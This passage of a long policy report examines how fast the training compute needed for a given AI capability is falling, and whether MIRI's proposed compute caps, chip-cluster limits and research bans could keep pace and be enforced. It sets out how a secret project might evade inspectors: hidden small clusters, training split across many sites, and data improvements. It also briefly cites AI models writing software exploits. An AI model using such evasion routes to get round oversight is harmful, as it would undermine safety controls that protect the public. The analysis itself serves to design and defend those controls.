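| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× |

Only one model set the record at 65 points, so that level has no line.

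The median of these twelve slopes is 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted geometric mean, choosing each level's weight by judgement. He gave the top three levels no weight because each of their lines passes through only two models. The result was 57×, which his title rounds to "60×". It depends heavily on the 45-point level. Without that level, and with his other weights unchanged, the mean falls to about 25×. Without the 25-point level as well, it falls to about 17×, close to the median.

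The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Scher doesn't believe that anyone improved training methods tenfold in that week. Ho, Denain and colleagues met a similar problem with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out a month apart and performed about equally well. GPT-5 used a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall in a year.

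The lines for the lowest levels also look steeper than they should. The weaker models that first reached these levels lack either a score or a compute estimate, so the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. When the first model is far above a line's level, the line starts too high and the later fall looks steeper. Scher gave the 5- and 10-point levels less weight for this reason.

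Taking older studies into account, Scher forecasts catch-up of about 20× over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. He doesn't use either headline figure as his forecast.

### Objections and reruns

One of several readers who challenged the analysis in the comments argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. Many people believe that the developers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so any later model would look efficient next to them. When Scher reran the analysis without the two, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell from 57× to 44×. The reader accepted that their claim was wrong but noted that the change was still large for two data points.

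The same reader doubted any method whose results varied so much. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the slopes ran from 1.15× to about 19,000×. When he included every estimate, one level implied a yearly fall by a factor of more than 10^16. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number, but that most of the slopes were still well above the 3× he used to believe. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of his result, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10× and 60×.

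Another complaint was that Artificial Analysis had only estimated some of the older models' scores, by a method it doesn't explain. When Scher restricted the data to models released since July 2024, most of which the company had tested itself, the median was 17× and the average 71×.

The most useful criticism was that one average covers both catching up with Grok or Llama and catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is harder because their developers probably use compute more efficiently. Most of those companies don't publish their compute, so many of their models are missing from the data. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. If so, including it would flatten the trend line for that level, but the reader expected missing models to bias the estimates downwards in general. Scher and the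 reader eventually agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Models and period | What falls | Yearly fall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Training compute to match AlexNet | 1.7× | Varies with the accuracy level chosen |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, about a decade from 2012 | Training compute for a given accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
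| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Main-run compute for a given prediction score | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3×, later 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 language models, up to 2025 | Training compute for a given capability on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Open language models, recent years | Cost of running a model, after hardware gains | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× on one test |
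| Scher | About 80 language models, 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given index score | 16× median, 57× average | His forecast is 20×, from 2× to 200× |

The estimates of about 3× or less come from image recognition, text prediction or the cost of use. The higher estimates use benchmarks and recent models, so they include some of the gains from post-training. Part of the apparent jump from 3× to 16× therefore comes from a change in what researchers count. Nobody has a good separate rate for post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated 3× a year, without explaining the estimate.

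The Epoch AI writer who reviewed most of these studies estimates the total, including post-training, at around 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×, though he admits that his number might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models because he wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so his figure is less suitable for a training cap. He also finds that this rate accounts for 45 per cent of his uncertainty about whether AI systems could set off runaway progress by improving their own software.

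For estimating how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall over the next year or two, 10× a year is a better starting guess than 3×. The 3× rate leaves out post-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement, and more recent studies that include some of it mostly find faster rates. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who argued against an indefinite halt) cites rates from 3× to 60×. He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. A compute cap weakens as much in four months at 60× a year as it would in fifteen months at 3×.

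### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and was one of only two models in Scher's data to reach 65. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24.

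He offered to bet on his forecast. The reader who had criticised his method declined because settling a bet takes time, and instead forecast about 3×10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 6×10^22 to 10^24. The central figure implies a fall of nearly 13× in a year. Although the two had argued at length about whether the method worked, their central forecasts differed by a factor of only 1.6. The reader added that the index would probably overstate true catch-up progress, so the forecast was not quite an estimate of that rate.

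A reader sceptical of the 60× rate gave an 80 per cent interval for the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with an upper end of 10^24 FLOP, exactly the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft. An 80 per cent interval leaves about a one in ten chance above its upper end, so even this sceptic gave roughly 90 per cent odds that within a year somebody could match the model with less compute than the threshold.

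The date has passed, but the index can no longer be used to check the forecasts, because Artificial Analysis has revised it and scores on the new version don't correspond to scores on the old one. The highest score at the end of September 2026 was 58, which Artificial Analysis's page on Claude Opus 5.5 gives for that model. Although this is below 65, it doesn't show that the two forecasts failed, since Claude Opus 5.5 is a frontier model a year newer than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and its lower score reflects a harder scale.

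A fair test of the forecast would require running DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small models of 2026 on the same benchmarks. It would also require compute estimates for the small models, which depend on what their developers disclose. Until someone does this, the forecast remains unresolved. Scher expected the mix of benchmarks to change and accepted this because he thought people in late 2026 would care most about the tasks of that time. But officials who wanted to lower a compute cap in step with efficiency gains would have to measure the same abilities every year, and the most convenient public measure changed within a year.

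### What a run of 10^24 FLOP can buy

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 times as much compute as MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP allows. If the compute needed to match it has fallen by 4× a year or faster since its release, a model trained at the limit could match it by now. At 3× a year, that would take until about December 2026. On almost any estimate in the table for recent language models, a model trained at the limit can now do roughly what the best open models could do in the autumn of 2025, at least on benchmarks. This is an inference from the rates, and only a direct comparison could confirm it.

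Ho, Denain and colleagues directly estimated progress at a fixed compute budget by grouping models by training compute and fitting a trend to the best models in each group. Among models close to 10^24 FLOP, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. At 0.3 units a year, developers would need about three and a half years to cover the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 without using more compute. Each trend is fitted to only four to seven models, and the trends for other budgets ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

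The fixed-budget rate is the closest thing to a measurement of progress under a compute cap, but the developers who made those gains could learn from the much larger models that others were training at the same time.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a small chatbot, nanochat, that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes about three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Eight H100s can perform at most about 9×10^19 FLOP in that time, less than a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval.

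### Why the rates might not last through a halt

All of these rates come from years when companies were free to train ever larger models. Several sources of the gains would change if governments banned that training.

Distillation is the clearest example, and the uncounted compute used to train the teacher model can be very large. One reader of Scher's post suggested that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first spending about 2×10^26 FLOP on GPT-4.5. If so, the figure for GPT-5's own training leaves out most of the compute behind it. Since a cap would rule out better teachers, the measured rate of efficiency gains might start high while small models caught up with the best pre-halt models, then fall sharply.

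It's hard to tell how much of the past rate came from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 6× without the models they believed were distilled and about 5× with them, so distillation made no visible difference. But companies often don't say whether they distilled a model, so the first sample probably still contains some distilled models. Scher thinks it's a mistake to leave them out, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. He notes one exception, a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's staff from Claude. During a halt, a government could similarly restrict access to the strongest old models, which would slow catch-up without limiting research.

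Some of the gain may come from better data. If efficiency rose 10× a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. A writer for Epoch AI argues that the two models don't look different enough to explain that, which is partly why he credits data, on which AI companies spend billions of dollars a year. Byrnes makes a rough guess at the sources of nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2.

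| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from selected educational text. A halt wouldn't erase the better datasets, but companies that could no longer sell stronger models each year might spend much less on new data. Some of the best data is also private, so a secret project couldn't download it.

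Only two of the four factors in Byrnes's guess, algorithms and data, reduce the number of FLOP needed. He puts their combined effect at 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The other two don't loosen a FLOP cap, but estimates from inside companies may include them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this partly counts work to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use might drop from 60 per cent to 40 until its engineers bring it back to 60. Amodei might call that a 1.5× improvement, although each FLOP does no more than before. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

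Past gains also came from a growing number of researchers. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of about 2.4× a year for research staff at the leading companies. At that rate, the total amount of research doubles in under ten months, and he estimates that each doubling makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the next doubling would take about fourteen months and the one after that about twenty-eight. Training runs were also growing, and Gundlach and colleagues argue in their study of the transformer that this growth may explain most of the measured progress.

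Tuning to benchmarks could make the rates look faster than they are. Developers train for the tests that customers and journalists watch, and test questions leak into training data. Both affect newer models more, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching its general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models did better on the reported ones by only 0.12 units, between two and three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and the difference could easily be chance. The writer for Epoch AI also expects the effect to be modest. Scher's index is also biased towards new models because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier. If a benchmark score overstates a small model's ability, a compute cap loses effect more slowly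 than the measured rate suggests.

Finally, some of the compute saved in training is needed later to run the model. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest reasoning setting, which makes them look more efficient to train. The newer of the two Alibaba Qwen models he compared needed about an eleventh of the older one's training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. At the prices Scher thought most realistic, running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, which is also about an elevenfold difference.

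The switch to reasoning gave developers a large one-time gain that they can't repeat during a halt. They might still gain from longer reasoning, but each increase would cost more to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models had been rising by 3× to 18× a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Scher doesn't think these higher costs protect anyone. He cites a study in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 each, and argues that a criminal or a hostile state would care much more about whether a model can do the job than about the cost of each attempt.

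## How far a cap can be lowered and still be enforced

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3× to 16× a year, governments have to keep lowering a cap to keep it equally strict. They could fail because they don't agree on the next cut, or because the cap drops so low that inspectors can't find the people who break it.

### Who can change the limits

Scher and colleagues would have a technical body led by a Director-General run MIRI's proposed agreement. The body would answer to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If the Director-General thought that waiting would be a security risk, he or she could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either country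 could block approval.

Less urgent changes also need both governments' approval. The technical body would propose new limits if its tests of newly trained models showed that methods were still improving. All member states would also meet every three years to review the agreement. In that time, efficiency gains of 3× a year would make an unchanged cap 27 times looser, and gains of 10× a year would make it 1,000 times looser.

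The emergency power suits a sudden jump in efficiency. If somebody found a method as valuable as the transformer, the Director-General could cut the thresholds the same day, and the two governments would have a month to talk. Steady gains are harder to handle because they require a long series of agreements. To keep the cap from ever becoming more than twice as loose as it was at the start, negotiators would have to agree on a cut every seven or eight months if efficiency improved 3× a year, and every three months if it improved 16×.

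Under the draft, if countries deadlock, the old limit stays in force and keeps getting weaker as algorithms improve, so a country that prefers a looser cap only has to refuse a cut. A country might well prefer one, since every cut bans training runs that were legal the day before. It could also easily defend its refusal, because published estimates of yearly algorithmic efficiency gains run from under 2× to about 60×, and it could probably find a respectable study to cite against the cut.

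Negotiators could write a yearly cut into the treaty that takes effect unless both countries agree to skip it. Scher and colleagues don't propose this, perhaps because they expect the research ban to make cuts rare. If enough research continued in secret to improve efficiency by 1.3× a year, the compute allowed under a cap would take more than two and a half years to become twice as effective. Automatic yearly cuts would be too strict if efficiency improved that slowly, and too slow to respond to a sudden jump.

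### The European Union's power to change its threshold

The European Union already has a compute threshold in law and a procedure for changing it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. The article also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which does not require a new law and should be much easier than getting two rival governments to agree.

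In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans to update the threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the classification. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), apparently with the threshold still at 10^25.

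In October 2025, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by outside experts it had recruited. It noted that the opinions were the experts' own and did not itself recommend a number. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing twice a year how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising.

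Erben and colleagues recognise that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but they weigh this against the limited number of models that regulators can assess and the chance that society will learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This could work for a reporting rule but not for a cap. Nobody could legally start a run above the cap, so setting each new cap at a tenth of the largest recent run would lower it at least tenfold at every update, even if algorithms had not improved.

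The European threshold is only a partial guide to how a cap would fare, because European officials were not trying to limit capability. Governments frightened enough to sign MIRI's agreement would have a stronger motive to act. But companies and their governments pressed for a looser rule in Europe even though it only imposed duties, and they would have more reason to oppose a ban. European officials also lacked good evidence about efficiency. Erben and colleagues say that experiments to measure it are prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could fund their own tests, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model at a time. Officials who wanted to lower a cap on schedule would need such tests every year.

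### Which clusters inspectors could find

How well inspectors can enforce a FLOP limit depends on how well they know where the chips are, so MIRI's draft also limits hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity must be in a facility that its owner has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place or work together over a fast network. Smaller sets can stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combines them or uses them for banned training.

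Scher and colleagues assume that H100 chips run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 16 of them would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. People with 16 undeclared chips could therefore easily reach the lower threshold, but would find the higher one impractical. The researchers also chose 16 because a set cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

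They are much less confident about finding clusters that small.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | How hard it is to find | When authorities expect to have registered it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
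| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | No method proposed | Never | 32 years |

Large data centres are easy to find because satellites can see their big buildings, cooling equipment and special power lines. One H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare with an average American home, so sixteen draw about as much as sixteen homes. Below about 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, informers, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. The researchers list eleven ways to locate chips and rate none of them even somewhat useful for finding a single chip.

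MIRI says the 16-chip limit "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". It is somewhat reassured that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, since no known training run has lasted that long and somebody might notice the run.

The draft gives each country 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit, but its appendix expects this to take two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 50 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in under eight months. Chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

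Their assumptions also give a rough idea of the lowest FLOP limit that inspectors could enforce against someone determined to cheat. At half speed, one H100 performs about 3.1×10^22 FLOP a year, so a hidden cluster of N chips performs

N × 3.1×10^22 FLOP a year.

To ensure that nobody could secretly finish a 10^24 FLOP run within a year, inspectors would have to find every cluster of more than 32 chips. If they could reliably find only clusters above 100 chips, a violator could reach 3×10^24 FLOP in that time. With a detection limit of 1,000 chips, a violator could reach 3×10^25 FLOP, more than the original GPT-4 took to train. The cap in MIRI's ban may therefore already be too low to enforce against a well-organised secret project. It would still bind ordinary companies, which make up most AI developers and have offices, employees and a lot to lose.

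### Keeping pace with efficiency gains

Now suppose the governments do agree to lower every limit in step with efficiency. The cluster limit has to fall too, because otherwise a legal, unmonitored set of chips could do more each year. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the limit falls from 16 chips to one after

t = log(16) / log(r) years,

which is about two and a half years at 3× a year and exactly one year at 16×. Most home computers have between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity, by MIRI's estimate, so the limit would reach them soon afterwards.

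| Yearly efficiency gain | Cluster limit reaches one H100 | Cluster limit reaches a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 6.1 years | 8.6 to 11.3 years |
| 3× | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 16× | 1 year | 1.4 to 1.8 years |

Scher and colleagues say that the technical body might have to cut the limit to eight chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, this cut would offset less than eight months of progress.

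These dates assume that the starting limits leave no margin that officials could let efficiency gains use up before the first cut.

A limit of one H100's worth of computing would burden people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. That much computing cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the limit would cover university laboratories, small engineering firms and film studios. The draft adds up the capacity of all the chips in one place, and its definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes that people could use for AI. Between three and ten good gaming computers would therefore be enough to exceed the limit, so it would also cover gaming cafés, some school computer rooms and perhaps a house full of students.

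For small clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the chips to a monitored data centre and letting the owners use them remotely. This would change little for companies that already rent computing power over the internet, but it makes little sense for a gaming PC. Countries would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The researchers considered registering every such chip but left it out, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the larger clusters. Registration would become more important as the limit fell, but it would do little about machines that people already owned. The draft has no means of enforcing a limit low enough to cover single home computers, and the researchers don't want it to have one.

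Officials could instead leave the cluster limit at 16 chips and lower only the FLOP thresholds. Ordinary owners would keep their computers, but inspectors would lose the long running time that MIRI is counting on to expose cheating. If the thresholds fell threefold each year, then after two and a half years 16 chips would reach the lowered ban in about six and a half weeks, down from two years at the start.

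Enforcement could also improve during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers could develop secure controls built into AI chips, which would let inspectors monitor them remotely, in two to five years. They think technicians could add such controls to existing chips within one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if authorities tracked every new one from the factory, the hidden stock would gradually wear out. Inspectors might then be able to find smaller clusters in the fifth year than in the first. If efficiency improves only 1.57× a year, as researchers measured in small experiments on data and model design, the controls might be ready before the cluster limit falls to the level of home computers. At 3× or more, the limit would probably reach that level first.

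### Models whose parameters are already public

Lowering the limit on new training does not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded. For these models, the draft relies on its ban on further training above 10^23 FLOP.

A limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would currently prevent quite a lot. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning. R1's total was about 4×10^24 FLOP, so the post-training took roughly 8×10^23, eight times the limit. But if post-training became 3× as efficient each year, the same improvement would fit under the limit in less than two years, or in nine months at 16× a year. Sixteen H100s can reach the limit in about 73 days, and their owner would not have to declare them.

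Officials would therefore have to lower the post-training limit along with the others, but compute is a weaker guide to capability here. Erben and colleagues write that it doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on any one task, so a government worried about a single dangerous skill, such as helping to design a pathogen, would learn little from the size of the run. Some gains need no training at all, so no FLOP limit would apply to them. Scher and colleagues mention that somebody might discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for this.

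A cap that kept pace with algorithmic efficiency gains would hold new models permanently below the best public ones. Anyone who wanted a strong model would then start from a public one, so every strong model that developers publish before an agreement makes the falling cap less useful.

### Training spread over many small sites

The cluster limit applies to each set of chips separately. If a project could divide one training run among many sites, each site might stay under the limit while the run as a whole far exceeded the ban's threshold. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, which could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The run would take longer in practice because chips exchange data much more slowly between sites than within one building.

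Scher and colleagues write that preventing dangerous training becomes much harder when the chips are "geographically dispersed in small clusters". They chose the limit of 16 partly to make such dispersed training difficult. The draft also prohibits networking unmonitored chips together, moving them between sites to defeat monitoring, and research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. If such methods got good enough, inspectors couldn't rely on counting chips at each site.

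Lowering the cluster limit has mixed effects on this problem. With a limit of one chip per site, the same run would need 1,600 sites, and each would probably involve another purchase and perhaps another person who might reveal the project. That makes a private group less likely to succeed, but a government that wanted to cheat would have less trouble because it could control the sites and the people. The researchers also expect no way to detect one-chip sites. If authorities couldn't find the sites, they would have to discover the project through the people running it.

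### Better chips

Hardware is improving as well as algorithms. The draft measures clusters by computing capacity, so a new chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four H100-equivalents. Better chips therefore don't loosen the limit, but they make it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to conceal.

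They also get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as in the earlier estimate of the cost of breaking a ban, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $31,000 ten years later. The price of a home computer with a third of an H100's capacity would buy a machine equal to an H100 after about four years, and the price of one with a tenth would do so after about eight. Even if algorithms stopped improving and officials never lowered the cluster limit, the number of people who could afford to break it would keep growing.

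For this reason the draft restricts research into algorithms, better AI chips and better ways of making those chips. Officials could add other topics later, and Scher and colleagues give the example of consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand the supply a little. This is meant to stop a country from stockpiling a huge number of chips, then leaving the agreement and training a superintelligence before anyone could react.

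The chip restrictions would keep faster chips from bringing forward the dates in the table above, when the cluster limit reaches home computers. They would not delay those dates, which already assume that hardware stands still. The draft allows member states to trade other advanced chips freely, but phones, laptops and games consoles use much of the same technology, so a ban on better manufacturing methods could slow progress in those too. Scher and colleagues expect the effects of monitoring production to be small, because AI chips have distinctive parts such as large amounts of fast memory. They don't estimate the effects of halting research.

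Chip research is fairly easy to monitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main hardware companies employ around a million people, too many to monitor individually, so they suggest monitoring the companies instead. A small group would have great trouble building a chip factory in secret.

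## Whether research that improves efficiency can be restricted

Inspectors can monitor chip factories because they are enormous and few. A better training algorithm is harder to monitor because it may begin as a few lines of code on a rented machine, and anyone who reads the code can copy it. MIRI wants to restrict this research anyway, because it expects better algorithms to make a compute cap less effective over time. Articles VIII and IX of its draft agreement describe how the research would be restricted.

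### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII covers research that would bring artificial superintelligence materially closer or make violations of the agreement harder to detect. It puts four kinds of work under the heading of Restricted Research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training over many sites or slipping under the FLOP limits
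- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify this research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work as long as their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do banned work, and no state could help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools or chips. The list covers so many kinds of help because a company in one country might hire somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want all three governments to be responsible.

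Research on particular applications would stay legal. The draft names medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks.

The draft doesn't say which projects belong in which class. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves that question aside and studies how governments could check compliance with whatever rules they chose. When a reader asked about the details of Article VIII, MIRI's side replied that it had no good answers yet.

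Even the wording of the first category is unsettled. Article VIII restricts methods that cut compute "dramatically", while the commentary that Scher and colleagues attach to it would cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The narrower wording would let steady gains continue. Twelve improvements of 10 per cent each, none of them dramatic, multiply to a little over threefold, which is the yearly gain the draft uses to justify the ban. The broader wording would cover thousands of ordinary papers a year.

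### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each state would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers who work near the restricted areas, tell them where the limits are, and punish those who cross them. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who make a banned discovery by accident, since researchers can't always predict what an experiment will show.

American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, with the person's own government present to prevent misconduct. They could track where those people work and place full-time auditors inside organisations such as former AI developers. Article X would protect whistleblowers by cancelling any secrecy clauses in their contracts and offering them and their families asylum.

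Scher lists 28 methods of checking. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and he suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft takes a more cautious approach to rewards, because governments might see them as bribes to betray one's country. MIRI considers legal protection for whistleblowers the easiest place to start, since it needs no new technology.

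Scher prefers automated review for companies that inspectors already know about. An AI program would read all of a company's code and report only that a file contained, say, a new training algorithm, so the inspectors would never see trade secrets. The program would have to be hard to fool, and the inspectors would need proof that the company had shown it everything.

Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but the history of biological weapons is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then built a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. His defection supports MIRI's confidence in whistleblowers, but it came more than a decade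 after the programme began.

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, MIRI's agreement would include inspections. Officials could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Each country would then have to rely on its own spies to monitor the other, as in the Cold War.

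### The approved list and its blind spot

The check that depends least on informers is the list of approved techniques, which inspectors would apply only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Inspectors would miss research like the development of the optimizer Muon. The programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024, largely through a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The draft lets anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. Each run took less than half an hour, so it used at most about 1.4×10^19 FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of the level at which inspectors would get involved.

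Scher cites an earlier MIRI study in which Peter Barnett examined the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could perform in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

The list has more effect once an algorithm is scaled up. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to make two changes to Muon before it worked well in larger runs. They then trained a demonstration model on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have missed the invention of Muon, but the run that demonstrated its value would have needed their approval. Scher relies on this need for scale, because a secret group that found a better algorithm on a few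 chips would want a big data centre to exploit it, and inspectors watch big data centres. He adds that inspectors could review all training on monitored chips, however small the run, so that only training on undeclared chips would escape review.

A group with its own hidden cluster could avoid the list. Improvements in training data could also get past it. The draft counts choosing and generating data as techniques, but a reviewer reading the code might not see that someone has chosen better text. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written text the training data may contain, or which subjects it may cover, and says that methods for proving what data a model was trained on need more research. If most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data, as Epoch AI suspects, this is a serious gap.

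### How many people would have to stop

Scher and colleagues argue that the ban is feasible partly because few people can do the work. Their estimates of that number depend on whom they count.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
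| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People who have taken a popular online course in machine learning | 4.8 million |
| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 8 million |
| Professional software developers | 47 million |

The first row comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory. The second row comes from the credits of six models, including GPT-5, with 470 contributors, and DeepSeek-V3, with 199. The credits list about 2,700 names in total, and Scher and colleagues roughly doubled that figure to account for companies that don't publish such lists. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall number.

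Governments already monitor more people than that. More than four million Americans have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and they accept background checks and limits on what they can publish. But they agreed to those terms in return for a job, while MIRI's draft would impose similar terms on people whose work had been legal until then.

Low estimates of how many people matter are most convincing for the largest training runs, because Luan was talking about people he would trust with a giant budget, which takes rare experience. Inventing a more efficient method may take a different sort of person. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, and Jordan was working outside the leading companies when he developed Muon. If a ban deterred 99.9 per cent of people, as Yudkowsky and Soares guess it might, then five of the 5,000 company staff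 would carry on, along with 70 of the conference-goers and 8,000 of Hugging Face's users. Most of those 8,000 would achieve nothing, but officials couldn't tell in advance which ones would succeed.

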